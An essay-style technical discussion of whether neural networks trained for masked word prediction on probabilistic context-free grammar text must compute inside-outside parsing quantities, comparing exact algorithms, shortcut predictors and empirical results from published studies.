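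*Spectral Learning of Latent-Variable PCFGs* (Cohen, Stratos and colleagues, 2012) studies grammars in which every symbol, such as a noun phrase, has several hidden subtypes that the training trees do not label. It proves that the parameters can be transformed using a separate invertible matrix for each symbol, and inside-outside will still return the correct total probability, αβ, for every symbol over every span. The paper's training method, which has been used in a working parser, estimates the parameters only up to such a transformation.

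A year later, in *Experiments with Spectral Learning of Latent-Variable PCFGs*, Cohen, Stratos and colleagues (2013) tested the method on English newspaper text. Its parsing accuracy was 88.05 per cent, against 87.76 for the standard training method, and training took about 10 hours instead of 187. They describe the transformations as "benign, in that they cancel in the inside-outside algorithm". However, the estimated parameters and some of the marginals could be negative, which made a few parses very poor until they took absolute values. They suspect the cause was error from the limited training data, as exact parameters would have given correct marginals.

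These matrices mix only the subtypes of a single symbol, so the marginals of the named symbols don't change. If Pa and Pb were two subtypes of one preterminal, its span marginal at the gap would be 0.34/0.34 = 1 in either version, and only the split between the subtypes would be hidden. A matrix that mixed noun phrases with verb phrases would also hide their separate marginals, without changing the predictions.

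The change of basis M makes inside and outside probabilities hard to find by inspecting single numbers in a network's states, but a probe that forms weighted sums of those states can undo M and recover each probability exactly. Span marginals are harder to recover because they require products of inside and outside probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues use a related idea to shrink their construction. They store 15 weighted sums instead of the inside probabilities of 20 phrase symbols. This version is only approximate because 15 numbers can't, in general, determine 20.

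### Parsing with holes

Substitution, differentiation and changes of basis all build phrases in order of length, as inside-outside does. In a transformer with one layer per phrase length, the number of layers therefore grows in proportion to sentence length. Jerad and colleagues' algorithm takes far fewer sequential steps because it also works with incomplete phrases.

They call a claim that a symbol can generate a certain span an item. A slashed item makes the same claim about a phrase with a hole in it, for example that S can generate words 1 to 3 if Pa takes the place of word 2. To check an ordinary item, the algorithm has two options:

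- Split the phrase. Choose a rule and a split point, and check both children.
- Cut out a smaller phrase. Choose a symbol and a span inside the phrase, check that the symbol can generate that span, and check the slashed item that remains around it.

Slashed items allow the same two moves. A split passes the hole to one child, and a cut goes through an intermediate phrase that contains the hole.

Cutting lets the algorithm divide a tree in the middle. In a 25-word sentence where every phrase consists of one word and a longer remainder, splitting from the top removes one word at a time and takes 24 steps. Jordan proved in 1869 that every tree has a node whose removal leaves no piece with more than half of the nodes. The algorithm can isolate the pieces around this node with one cut and one split, then divide each piece the same way.

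A parse tree for n words has 2n − 1 nodes, so the process takes at most about 2 log₂(2n) steps, plus a constant. That is roughly 12 steps for 25 words and 22 for 1,000 words. The first construction of Zhao and colleagues needs 49 and 1,999 layers for the same lengths. Each step takes several layers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that the number of steps grows logarithmically with sentence length, while the number of layers in Zhao and colleagues' construction grows linearly.

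The right place to cut isn't known in advance, so the transformer tries all possible cuts in parallel. A slashed item has four endpoints, so there are on the order of n⁴ items, and each one allows on the order of n² cuts. Every combination of item and cut gets its own blank symbol in the input, so the input needs on the order of n⁶ blank symbols, or about 244 million for a 25-word sentence, before counting the different grammar symbols.

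Unambiguous grammars, which give each sentence at most one tree, require much less computation. Jerad and colleagues handle them with an algorithm that confirms items from the bottom up. Once it has confirmed one child of a possible phrase, the phrase depends only on the other child, so the open items form chains. Because the grammar is unambiguous, at most one chain connects any two items, and the transformer can follow long chains in few steps. The algorithm needs n³ blank symbols, or about 15,600 for 25 words, but the number of repeated layers grows with the square of log n.

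### From recognition to probabilities

These theorems concern recognition, a yes-or-no question, but masked prediction needs probabilities. Replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication isn't enough to get them, because the recognition algorithm can confirm a single tree in several ways. In "a a a", for example, the algorithm can confirm Ra over the last two words by splitting the phrase or by cutting out either of the two words. This repetition doesn't affect a yes-or-no answer, but a sum would count the same 0.64 three times and give Ra an inside probability of 1.92.

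One remedy is to cut each tree only at the smallest phrase that covers more than half of the words. Any two phrases covering more than half must overlap, so one lies inside the other, and each tree has exactly one smallest such phrase. In "a a a" this phrase is Ra over the last two words. The weight of S with a hole for Ra is 0.5 and the inside probability of Ra is 0.64, so multiplying them counts the tree once, at 0.32. A similar rule works for phrases that already have a hole.

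An outside probability is then the weight of a slashed item that spans the whole sentence. For example, the outside probability of 0.32 for Pa at the gap in "a ? a" is the weight of S with a hole for Pa in second place. Jerad and colleagues note that inside-outside can take this form, but their theorems do not cover it. Most slashed items have no counterpart in the inside-outside chart. A 25-word sentence has 325 spans but 20,150 pairs of one span strictly inside another, and each of these can have a weight for every pair of symbols.

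Numerical precision is another obstacle. The transformers in these proofs use numbers with only about log n bits, which is enough for positions and yes-or-no answers. The probability of a parse tree over n words is a product of 2n − 1 rule probabilities, so writing it exactly can take a number of bits proportional to n. A probabilistic version of the theorem would have to allow more bits or accept rounding.

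### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Repeated layers are needed because an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers and numbers of that size can compute only functions in TC⁰. These are functions that circuits can compute with a depth that stays constant as the input grows. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow with log n, and most researchers believe that it contains problems outside TC⁰.

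Evaluating logical formulas such as "(true or false) and (false or true)" is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. The true formulas form an unambiguous context-free language. If the two classes differ, as most researchers believe, no fixed-depth transformer can recognise this language at every length. Jerad and colleagues prove that a transformer can do so without blank symbols if it repeats its layers about log n times and the formulas are in postfix notation, where each operator follows its operands.

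The limit on recognition also applies to masked prediction. A PCFG can generate a formula followed by its value, with one symbol for true formulas and another for false ones. To predict that symbol when it is masked, an optimal predictor must evaluate the formula. On the same assumption, no fixed-depth transformer of this kind can predict optimally on such text at every length, by inside-outside or any other method. The limit therefore gives no reason to prefer one exact algorithm over another. It also doesn't apply to every grammar. For example, fixed-depth transformers can recognise correctly nested brackets of several types.

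Jerad and colleagues also trained transformers to recognise several languages and report the best of five runs. Repeating layers raised accuracy on postfix formulas from 67 to 75 per cent, but lowered it from 80 to 78 per cent on formulas in the usual notation and from 68 to 67 per cent on palindromes. Adding blank symbols as well raised the last two to 81 and 72 per cent. The ability to run a parallel algorithm evidently didn't ensure that the transformers learned one.

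### Looking the answer up

The complexity limits concern sentences of unbounded length. If sentence length is capped, a large enough network can store every answer. A complete table needs one entry for each position of the gap and each setting of the other words, which is nVⁿ⁻¹ entries for sentences of n words and a vocabulary of V words. With a vocabulary of eight words, the table has about 17 million entries at length 8 and 8 × 10²⁴ at length 27, if it includes ungrammatical sentences.

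Like a complete table, the transformers of Zhao and colleagues work only up to a maximum length, so the argument from economy is the only reason to prefer them.

A partial table can be small enough that that argument doesn't rule it out. In Parley's grammar, the lowest phrases consist of two or three words from a vocabulary of eight. There are only 64 + 512 = 576 such sequences, so a network could memorise the inside probabilities for all of them and compute only those for larger phrases. Its predictions would still be exact, and its states would contain the correct inside probabilities for short phrases, but it would have looked those up without applying any rule.

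### Whether these are all one algorithm

Supporters of the view that optimal prediction leads to inside-outside can reply that most of these methods are the same dynamic program in another order or notation. All of them except the table compute Z, a sum of exponentially many products, by taking out shared factors. Eisner calls reversing the loops over positions "merely a cosmetic change" and shows how to rearrange the top-down computation of marginals into backpropagation. He also cites work by Goodman that describes most parsing algorithms within a single framework.

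The methods nevertheless differ in what they compute and what they cost:

| Method | Numbers it computes | Cost for one hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Inside-outside | Inside and outside probabilities | One pass up and one down |
| Substitution | Inside probabilities of completed sentences | One pass up per candidate |
| Backpropagation | Inside and outside probabilities | One pass up and one down |
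| Top-down marginals | Inside probabilities and span marginals | One pass up and one down |
| Change of basis | Mixtures of inside probabilities and of outside probabilities | Two passes, possibly with more non-zero rules |
| Slashed items | Weights of phrases with and without holes | About log n steps, with up to n⁶ combinations |
| Complete table | None | One step, with nVⁿ⁻¹ entries |

The reply is right about backpropagation, which performs the same multiplications as the outside recursion and stores the same results. It is also convincing for a change of basis, at least if it doesn't matter which coordinates a network uses, because each stored vector corresponds to exactly one vector of the original algorithm and the steps come in the same order.

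Substitution fits the reply only in part, because it runs the inside algorithm repeatedly without the outside recursion. A network that worked this way would use the grammar's rules and share work between trees, as the argument from economy requires, but it would not need outside probabilities for larger phrases.

The reply is even weaker for slashed items. Eisner's cosmetic changes all preserve the order he considers crucial, from narrow spans to wide ones, which the outside pass then reverses. The slashed method abandons this order to save steps, and most of the quantities it computes do not appear in the usual chart. Both methods still use the grammar's rules and reuse partial results, but that makes them the same algorithm only under a very broad definition.

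The reply doesn't apply to a complete table, which involves no dynamic programming. How well it works for the other methods depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms. On the broadest definition, the claim that an optimal network runs inside-outside means little more than that it adds up tree probabilities without listing the trees. The claim that the network also computes an outside probability for every phrase is much more specific, and optimality alone can't establish it, because substitution gives the same predictions without computing those probabilities.

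## The view that trained networks rely on shortcuts and approximations

The methods compared so far all return the exact probabilities, but trained networks only approximate them. Supporters of the shortcut view argue that approximation takes far less computation than exact parsing. For some grammars, including the three-word grammar, a shortcut gives the exact probabilities.

### An exact shortcut

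Count each a as +1 and each b as −1, and let s₁ and s₃ be the signs of the first and third words. The optimal prediction for a hidden middle word is then

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)}=(s_1+s_3)\log 4$$

For "a ? a" the signs add up to 2, so the odds are 4² = 16 to 1 and the probability is again 16/17. For "a ? b" the signs cancel and the odds are even. The calculation involves no spans, phrase symbols or rules. It also suits a neural network, whose last layer typically adds up a score for each word and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them.

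The shortcut works because the first and third words are independent given the middle word. If the middle word is a, each neighbour is a with probability 0.8, and both are a with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. By Bayes' rule, each neighbour multiplies the odds that the middle word is a by 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the neighbour is a, and by 1/4 if it is b. The odds start out even, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A process without phrases, which picks the first word at random and then repeats the previous word with probability 0.8, generates the same sentences with the same probabilities.

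The shortcut is less reliable when more words are hidden. If a hidden neighbour counts as 0, the rule still gives the correct odds of 4 to 1 for the second word of "a ? ?". It gives the third word even odds because that word has no visible neighbour, but the true probability of "a" there is 0.68.

Different rule probabilities can make the shortcut useless even with a single hidden word. Suppose that Ra and Rb rewrite as follows:

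- Ra → Pa Pa (0.4), Pb Pb (0.4), Pa Pb (0.1), or Pb Pa (0.1)
- Rb → Pa Pb (0.4), Pb Pa (0.4), Pa Pa (0.1), or Pb Pb (0.1)

The middle word is now a with probability 0.8 if the outer words match, and with probability 0.2 if they differ. Whether an a in first place makes an a in the middle more or less likely therefore depends on the third word, and a sum of separate contributions can't express that. The best additive predictor gives every word probability 1/2, so its loss is 0.693, while the optimal loss is 0.500.

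In larger grammars, many of the visible words belong to the same phrases. The visible words therefore usually remain dependent on one another even given the hidden word, so a simple sum is at best an approximation.

### Predicting with part of the chart

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues measured how much worse prediction gets when inside-outside ignores most of the grammar. They report perplexity, e raised to the power of the average loss. A predictor with a perplexity of 50 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among 50 equally likely words. With one word hidden at a time, the full algorithm had a perplexity of 50.80 on 200 sentences from their English grammar.

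They then restricted the computation to 45 preterminals and to the most frequent of the grammar's roughly 880 phrase symbols. In some versions they also compressed the values for 20 phrase symbols into 15 or 10 weighted sums, one for each attention head in a layer. They tested how well each version parsed English newspaper sentences with hand-annotated trees. They measured this with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases the parser finds.

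| Phrase symbols kept | Perplexity | Increase | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.80 | – | 78.77 |
| 40 | 54.09 | 6.5% | 75.43 |
| 20 | 55.16 | 8.6% | 71.91 |
| 20, compressed to 15 sums | 55.52 | 9.3% | 71.33 |
| 20, compressed to 10 sums | 57.05 | 12.3% | 65.31 |
| 10 | 59.57 | 17.3% | 60.32 |

With 20 phrase symbols, about 2 per cent of the total, the average loss rises by 0.08. The increase is small because a few symbols account for most phrases in English newspaper text, so the omitted entries rarely matter much. Even the version with 10 symbols parses far better than a baseline that always branches to the right, which scores below 40.

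A predictor can therefore come within 10 per cent of the optimal perplexity without computing most of the span marginals. However, all these versions still fill a chart, working from short spans to long ones and back. The version with 15 heads would need 51 layers for a 25-word sentence. The results are evidence that a network doesn't need a complete chart to predict this well, but they don't show that it could do so without any chart.

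### How close trained networks come to the optimum

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks of several sizes on ten million sentences from the same grammar. On new sentences, perplexity was 110.57 with one layer, 105.79 with three and 104.58 with six. The best network, with 12 layers and 24 heads per layer, reached 104.5. Its average loss was only 0.06 lower than that of the one-layer network, which has no further layers to build larger phrases out of smaller ones. Most of what these networks learned to predict therefore doesn't seem to depend on step-by-step parsing.

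The figure of 50.80 is for sentences with one hidden word, whereas the networks had to fill several gaps at once, at a masking rate that Zhao and colleagues do not state. Extra gaps raise the lowest possible loss because less of the sentence is visible. In the three-word grammar, the optimal loss for the middle word is 0.374 when both neighbours are visible and 0.500 when the third word is also hidden. Comparing the networks' figures with 50.80 therefore does not show that the networks were twice as uncertain as necessary. Zhao and colleagues do not give the optimal perplexity for their training task, so their results do not show how close the networks came to it.

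Also in 2023, Jumelet and Zuidema compared trained networks' predictions directly with the optimal ones in *Transparency at the Source*. They derived a grammar with 2.5 million rules from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books, and used it to generate 7.5 million training sentences. For masked prediction, they hid one word at a time and computed the optimal probabilities with the inside-outside algorithm. The lowest possible perplexity was 63.9. Their three masked networks, small versions of BERT and two related models, had perplexities between 71.1 and 71.9, which is 11 to 13 per cent higher.

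They also trained two causal networks, which predict each word from the words before it. The lowest possible perplexity for this task was 183.1, and the networks reached 192.8 and 194.2, a gap of 5 to 6 per cent. The bound for causal prediction is less certain, because the program that computes it was so slow that Jumelet and Zuidema used a sample of only 1,100 word probabilities. But the causal networks' log-probabilities also matched the true ones more closely, accounting for about 97 per cent of the variation, compared with about 93 per cent for the masked networks.

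The gaps may partly reflect the size of the networks. All five had eight layers and fewer than 16 million parameters. When Jumelet and Zuidema varied the number of layers in a masked network from 1 to 20, larger networks did better but still fell well short of the optimum. More data helped the causal networks throughout, but the masked networks stopped improving at about 500,000 sentences.

A gap of 11 to 13 per cent is large enough to allow substantial shortcuts. It lies between the increases that Zhao and colleagues found for inside-outside with 20 and with 10 phrase symbols, although the two grammars differ and the percentages may not be comparable. In the three-word grammar, a predictor that uses only the word to the left of the mask, and so ignores half of the visible words, has a perplexity 13 per cent above the optimum.

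### Similar predictions, different representations

The gap in loss is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, d, between the true distribution and the network's distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that the network gives to any set of words is off by at most √(d/2) on average. For the best masked network of Jumelet and Zuidema, d is about 0.107, so this limit is about 0.23. The errors may still be concentrated in a few contexts. A gap of 0.107 allows a divergence of 1 in up to about a tenth of all contexts if the predictions are almost perfect everywhere else.

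No similar limit applies to how different the network's internal states can be. Even two exact predictors can differ internally, as the additive shortcut and the inside-outside chart do in the three-word grammar.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study the last step of networks that score each possible word by the dot product of the context's final embedding and a vector for that word. They restate a known theorem that if two such networks give identical probabilities in every context, and their embeddings and word vectors vary in enough directions, then the final embeddings of one network are an invertible linear transformation of those of the other.

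This theorem somewhat supports the view that optimal prediction constrains a network's states. In the three-word grammar, the final embedding can be a single number proportional to the log-odds of a over b, and every optimal network with a one-number embedding must produce the same number, up to a constant factor. But the theorem doesn't apply to earlier layers, where a chart would normally be. It also requires the vocabulary to have more words than the embedding has numbers, which will rarely be true of networks trained on toy grammars with few words.

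Nielsen and colleagues prove that when two networks' predictions are close but not equal, even their final embeddings can be very different. They start with a network that has a vector for each word. These vectors have the same length but different directions, and the embedding of each context points closest to the vector of its most likely word. A second network assigns the same vectors to different words and moves the embeddings so that each context is still closest to the same word. This changes where the other words lie relative to the context, and for some reassignments no linear transformation turns one set of embeddings into the other. As the word vectors grow longer, both networks give almost all the probability to the most likely word, so the divergence between their predictions shrinks towards zero while the embeddings stay just as different.

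Nielsen and colleagues found similar differences between image classifiers that performed about equally well, so the problem also occurs outside artificial constructions. But the proof does not apply directly to PCFG text, because it requires nearly certain predictions. An optimal predictor gives each symbol probability 1/2 in "a ? b", and a network that was certain there would have a much higher loss.

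The loss penalizes errors in log-probability much less for improbable words. Suppose a word has a true probability of one in a million and the network gives it one in ten thousand. The log-probability is wrong by 4.6, but the error adds only about 0.0001 to the loss. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, most words are improbable in any given context, so a network can get many of their log-probabilities wrong and still have nearly optimal loss. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between distributions, and prove that networks whose predictions are close by that measure have similar final embeddings.

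### Performance on ambiguous grammars

If trained networks rely on shortcuts, they should have more trouble with grammars that give most sentences many plausible trees. Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023), in *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, tested this with transformers that output parse trees instead of words. CKY, also called CYK, is the chart parser that finds the most probable tree. They generated three random grammars with 20 symbols each and different numbers of rules, and trained each network on about 200,000 sentences with their CKY trees. Adding more data no longer improved the results.

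They measured ambiguity by the entropy of the tree given the sentence, which is zero if every sentence has only one possible tree. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this field, an entropy of 9.74 corresponds to about 17,000 equally likely trees. The networks' scores are F1 against the CKY trees, and this time the phrase labels have to match too.

| | 100 rules | 400 rules | 800 rules |
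|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the tree | 0.35 | 3.99 | 9.74 |
| Standard transformer | 98.31 | 87.86 | 74.80 |
| Same weights in every layer | 98.61 | 89.89 | 79.91 |
| Same weights, trees from gradients | 99.06 | 91.07 | 81.78 |

Accuracy falls steeply as ambiguity rises, which Khalighinejad and colleagues take as a sign that the networks do not run anything like CKY. The standard transformer's trees were also clearly less probable than the CKY trees, by an average of 0.45 in log-probability per rule on the most ambiguous grammar. Its errors were therefore more serious than choosing the wrong tree from several almost equally probable ones, as can happen with an ambiguous sentence.

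The last two rows of the table show that a network does better when its design resembles the algorithm. Using the same weights in every layer makes it apply the same operation repeatedly, as a recursion does. The last version computes a score for the sentence and predicts the tree from the gradient of that score with respect to the network's internal states. Khalighinejad and colleagues chose this design because backpropagation through a chart can produce the CKY tree, much as it produces outside probabilities in Eisner's account.

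Khalighinejad and colleagues trained BERT to label each span of an English newspaper sentence independently, without a chart, and it reached an F1 of 95.64. A parser that ran a version of CKY on top of BERT reached 95.48 and took about twice as long. Accurate trees for ordinary text are therefore not good evidence that a network runs a parsing algorithm.

The results for random grammars are only indirect evidence about masked prediction. The networks had to reproduce the single most probable tree, while an optimal word predictor averages over all trees and may not need to identify the best one. A network could fail this test and still approximate the span marginals well. Khalighinejad and colleagues also limit their conclusion to their set-up, since other architectures or training losses might do better.

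### Rare sentences and average loss

Random grammars with many rules make nearly every sentence ambiguous. If difficult sentences are rare instead, a network can fail on them at almost no cost. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, analyse this for networks that predict the next word. They divide a grammar into subgrammars, each consisting of a group of symbols and all the rules that expand them, and prove that the divergence from the optimum is a sum of contributions from the subgrammars. If the network's predictions within a subgrammar don't depend on the words before it, the sum takes a simple form:

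$$D=\sum_i p_i D_i$$

Here pᵢ is the probability that subgrammar i occurs, and Dᵢ is the network's divergence on the text that subgrammar i generates. A large error on a rare subgrammar therefore adds little to the total.

Averaging has the same effect in masked prediction. Suppose 99 per cent of the text comes from the original three-word grammar and 1 per cent from the version in which the additive shortcut fails, written with a separate two-word vocabulary. An additive predictor of the middle word would be optimal on the original sentences and lose 0.193 on each of the others. Its average loss relative to the optimum would be 0.0019, which raises perplexity by 0.2 per cent. That is far smaller than the gaps Jumelet and Zuidema found, although the predictor has learned nothing about how the words interact in the second grammar.

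Schulz and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in a small transformer, which they trained on nested brackets until its loss was very low and then tested on unusual but grammatical strings. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in all of these strings. The network's error stayed low when the strings grew longer without deeper nesting, but increased when they grew longer through deeper nesting. Deeply nested strings are rare in the training text, so these errors barely affected the average loss. They leave open whether the network was too small to represent the rule or training failed to find it, but they conjecture that a transformer of this size could handle very deep nesting with the right weights.

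Defenders of the parsing view can reply that a predictor with even slightly more loss than necessary is not Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal predictor must be right on every sentence the grammar can generate, including rare sentences with many competing trees. Shortcuts that work on ordinary sentences may fail on these, so a network may have to parse to achieve the last small reductions in loss. If the same mechanism also handles ordinary sentences, the network parses those too, even though a shortcut would have been enough.

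The reply is more convincing for some grammars than for others. Where local ambiguity is as common as in the grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li, ignoring it would noticeably increase a network's loss. Recursion can also make errors add up. One grammar that Schulz and colleagues consider rewrites S to x with probability p and to "(S and S)" otherwise. If the network makes the same average error each time it expands S, the total divergence is proportional to 1/(2p − 1), the expected number of times S appears. With p = 0.9 this number is 1.25, and with p = 0.55 it is 10.

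For trained networks, however, the reply depends on whether training continues long enough to correct errors on rare sentences. The bracket experiment shows that a network can have a very low loss while still making such errors. It tested only next-word prediction on an unambiguous grammar, so it provides little evidence about whether a masked network would weigh competing trees correctly. A more direct test would compare a masked network's predictions with the exact probabilities on rare, highly ambiguous sentences, and report these errors separately from the average loss.

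## Whether the optimal predictor determines span marginals

The grammar is enough to compute a sentence's span marginals, but a network trains only on sentences. Its predictions determine the marginals only if all grammars with the same optimal predictor also have the same marginals. For phrases of several words, such grammars can give completely different marginals unless something else restricts which grammars are possible.

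### A single prediction

In matrix notation, the formula for the optimal prediction at a gap is

$$p = E\pi$$

where p is the predicted distribution over words and π lists the posterior probabilities of the preterminals. Each column of E is the emission vector of one preterminal, which lists the probability that it produces each word. Suppose one knows E but not the rest of the grammar. In the three-word grammar, the predicted probability of a is then simply the posterior probability of Pa.

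Now take a grammar with the same two words but three preterminals, X, Y and Z, which produce a with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. The optimal prediction for a is 0.5 if Z is certain to fill the gap, if X and Y are equally likely and Z is impossible, or in any mixture of these two cases. A prediction of 0.5 is therefore compatible with any posterior probability of Z from 0 to 1.

If the emission vectors are linearly independent, only one π can produce a given prediction. Otherwise, some nontrivial combination of them equals zero. Here it is X + Y − 2Z, because 0.9 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the same holds for b. The entries of each emission vector add up to 1, so the coefficients of any such combination add up to zero. If Z has nonzero probability, we can therefore shift a little of it equally to X and Y without changing the total or the prediction.

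Independence requires at least as many words as preterminals. A normal English vocabulary has far more words than the 720 preterminals in the English grammar of Zhao and colleagues, but a large vocabulary doesn't guarantee independence. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) assume independence outright in *Masked prediction tasks*, which studies what masked prediction reveals about hidden states.

Even without independence, a prediction can narrow the possible probabilities of X and Y. A prediction of 0.7 for a means that X is more probable than Y by exactly 0.5, so the probability of X is between 0.5 and 0.75. A prediction of 0.9 is possible only if X is certain.

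Even with independence, a nearly optimal prediction may be of little use for inferring the posterior over preterminals. If two preterminals produce the token *a* with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, an error of 0.01 in the predicted probability of *a* changes the inferred posterior by 0.5.

### From all predictions to sentence probabilities

A single prediction concerns only the preterminal at the masked position. Learning anything about larger phrases requires combining predictions from many contexts, and the natural first step is to recover the probabilities of whole sentences.

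Brook showed in 1964 how to do this when every string of words is possible. Choose a reference sentence x° and change it into the target sentence x one word at a time, from left to right. At each step, the predictor gives the odds of the new word against the old one, and the product of these odds is the ratio of the two sentence probabilities:

$$\frac{P(x)}{P(x^\circ)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid x_1\ldots x_{i-1},\,x^\circ_{i+1}\ldots x^\circ_n)}{P(x^\circ_i\mid x_1\ldots x_{i-1},\,x^\circ_{i+1}\ldots x^\circ_n)}$$

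In the three-word grammar, changing one word at a time turns "a a a" into "b b b" in three steps. The odds of b against a are 1 to 4 for "? a a", even for "b ? a", and 4 to 1 for "b b ?". Their product is 1, so the two sentences are equally probable. The same method shows that "a b a" and "b a b" are each 1/16 as probable as "a a a", and the other four sentences are each 1/4 as probable. The eight ratios, including 1 for "a a a" itself, add up to 3.125. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, "a a a" has probability 1/3.125 = 0.32, which matches the grammar. The twelve single-gap predictions therefore determine the probability of every sentence.

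*A Conditional-Distribution Framework for Validating Synthetic Multivariate Data* (2026) states the general theorem that two distributions over strings of the same length are identical if both give every string a positive probability and they agree on the distribution of each word given all the others.

The optimal predictions are always consistent with each other because they all come from one distribution, but a trained network's predictions may not be. We can get from "a a a" to "b b a" by changing the first two words in either order, and a network with slightly wrong odds may give a different ratio between the sentences' probabilities for each order. In that case, no distribution over sentences matches its predictions exactly. *The Space of Compatible Full Conditionals is a Unimodular Toric Variety* treats the existence and uniqueness of a joint distribution for a set of conditionals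 as separate questions. Errors also accumulate with each word changed. If a network overestimates each of 25 odds by 1 per cent, it overestimates the ratio between two 25-word sentences by 28 per cent.

### Impossible strings and sentence length

Most grammars make many strings impossible, so Brook's method works only between sentences connected by a chain of possible sentences, each differing from the previous one in a single word. "The dog barks" and "the dogs bark" differ in two words, and changing only one of them breaks agreement. They are still connected through "the dog barked" and "the dogs barked".

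Some grammars have no such detours. If a language contains only "a a" and "b b", the visible word always reveals the hidden one, so the optimal predictor is the same whether "a a" makes up 1 per cent of the text or 99 per cent. The same is true of balanced brackets of a single type. Changing one bracket always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so no two sentences are connected. A predictor can fill any single gap with certainty by counting, and its predictions don't depend on how probable the different sentences are.

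In general, single-gap predictions determine the probability ratios between sentences in the same connected group, but not each group's total probability. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (2026) shows that a distribution matching the predictions may even give an entire group probability zero if predictions are unconstrained in contexts that never occur.

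Sentences of different lengths are never connected, because replacing a word doesn't change the length. An end-of-sentence marker doesn't help, because adding a word also moves the marker, which changes two positions. The predictor can therefore determine at most the probability of each sentence among sentences of the same length. Some rule probabilities remain undetermined as a result, but this matters less for span marginals, which depend only on the relative probabilities of the trees for one sentence. For example, suppose S rewrites to two copies of itself with probability p and to the word a otherwise. The value of p affects how long the sentences are, but all trees for a given sentence are equally probable whatever p is, so the span marginals don't depend on it.

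Hiding several words at once removes the problem of impossible strings. We can start with all words hidden, then predict and reveal them one at a time from left to right. If the predictor is correct for every set of hidden words, the product of the probabilities it gives the actual words is the probability of the sentence. For "a b a" in the three-word grammar, this is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. We can also compare the probabilities of the two four-symbol bracket sentences, "(())" and "()()", because both are possible when the middle two brackets are hidden.

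Moreno-Muñoz, Recasens and Hauberg (2023), in *On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood*, prove a related identity for the training objective. The log-probability of a whole sequence equals the sum, over every possible number of hidden tokens, of the average log-probability that the model gives to a hidden token. They point out that training with a fixed masking rate uses only part of this sum, so it gives a biased estimate of the sequence's log-probability. BERT, for example, would hide 76 of 512 tokens.

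If training instead hides each word independently, every set of hidden words eventually occurs, and an exactly optimal predictor must give the correct probabilities for all of them. In practice, some sets are so unlikely that they never occur. At a rate of 15 per cent, for example, the chance of hiding every word of a 25-word sentence is about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹.

The optimal predictor depends only on the sentence probabilities, because each prediction is a ratio of sums of them. Two grammars that give every sentence the same probability therefore have the same optimal predictor, whichever tokens are masked. Whether predictions determine span marginals depends on whether such grammars can have different trees.

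### Same sentences, different trees

The three-word grammar has a left-branching twin, in which the first two words form a phrase instead of the last two:

- S → La Pa (0.5), or Lb Pb (0.5)
- La → Pa Pa (0.64), Pb Pa (0.16), Pb Pb (0.16), or Pa Pb (0.04)
- Lb → Pb Pb (0.64), Pa Pb (0.16), Pa Pa (0.16), or Pb Pa (0.04)
- Pa → a (1)
- Pb → b (1)

Each sentence has one tree in each grammar. Its probability is 0.5 times the probability of the rule that produces the two-word phrase.

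| Sentence | Original grammar | Left-branching twin | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a a | Ra → Pa Pa (0.64) | La → Pa Pa (0.64) | 0.32 |
| a a b | Ra → Pa Pb (0.16) | Lb → Pa Pa (0.16) | 0.08 |
| a b a | Ra → Pb Pa (0.04) | La → Pa Pb (0.04) | 0.02 |
| a b b | Ra → Pb Pb (0.16) | Lb → Pa Pb (0.16) | 0.08 |
| b a a | Rb → Pa Pa (0.16) | La → Pb Pa (0.16) | 0.08 |
| b a b | Rb → Pa Pb (0.04) | Lb → Pb Pa (0.04) | 0.02 |
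| b b a | Rb → Pb Pa (0.16) | La → Pb Pb (0.16) | 0.08 |
| b b b | Rb → Pb Pb (0.64) | Lb → Pb Pb (0.64) | 0.32 |

The grammars are string-equivalent, so they have the same optimal predictor. But words 2 and 3 form a phrase with probability 1 in the original grammar and probability 0 in the other.

We can also combine the two grammars by having the root use the original rules with probability θ and the twin's rules with probability 1 − θ. S then rewrites to Pa Ra or Pb Rb with probability θ/2 each, and to La Pa or Lb Pb with probability (1 − θ)/2 each. Every sentence now has two trees. If P is the sentence's original probability, the right-branching tree has probability θP and the left-branching tree has probability (1 − θ)P, so the total is still P. The marginal of span (2,3) is therefore θP/P = θ for every sentence, while the optimal predictor is the same for every θ.

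The single-word entries in the chart don't change with θ. For "a ? a", one tree contributes 0.32θ to the outside probability of Pa at the gap and the other contributes 0.32(1 − θ), for a total of 0.32. The outside probability of Ra over the last two words does change with θ, since it is 0.5θ.

The marginal can also differ between sentences. If we replace Ra and Rb with four symbols, one for each two-word phrase, and do the same for La and Lb, the root has 16 rules, two for each sentence. We can then divide each sentence's probability between its two trees in any proportion, so the eight marginals for span (2,3) can be set freely without changing the predictor.

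More training can't resolve this, because the text is the same for every θ and so gives a network of any architecture no evidence about θ. A preference for simple grammars would favour the original grammar and its twin (12 rules each) over the combined grammar (22 rules). But it gives no reason to choose between those two, which assign completely different phrases.

### Same trees, different labels

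Ambiguity can remain even when the tree's shape is known. Consider two-word sentences in which "a a" and "b b" have probability 0.41 each, and "a b" and "b a" have probability 0.09 each. One grammar generates them using preterminals Pa and Pb and four root rules with these probabilities. Another uses two noisy preterminals, Qa and Qb. Qa produces a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1, Qb does the opposite, and the root rewrites to Qa Qa or Qb Qb with probability 0.5 each. The second grammar also gives "a a" a probability of 0.5 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41.

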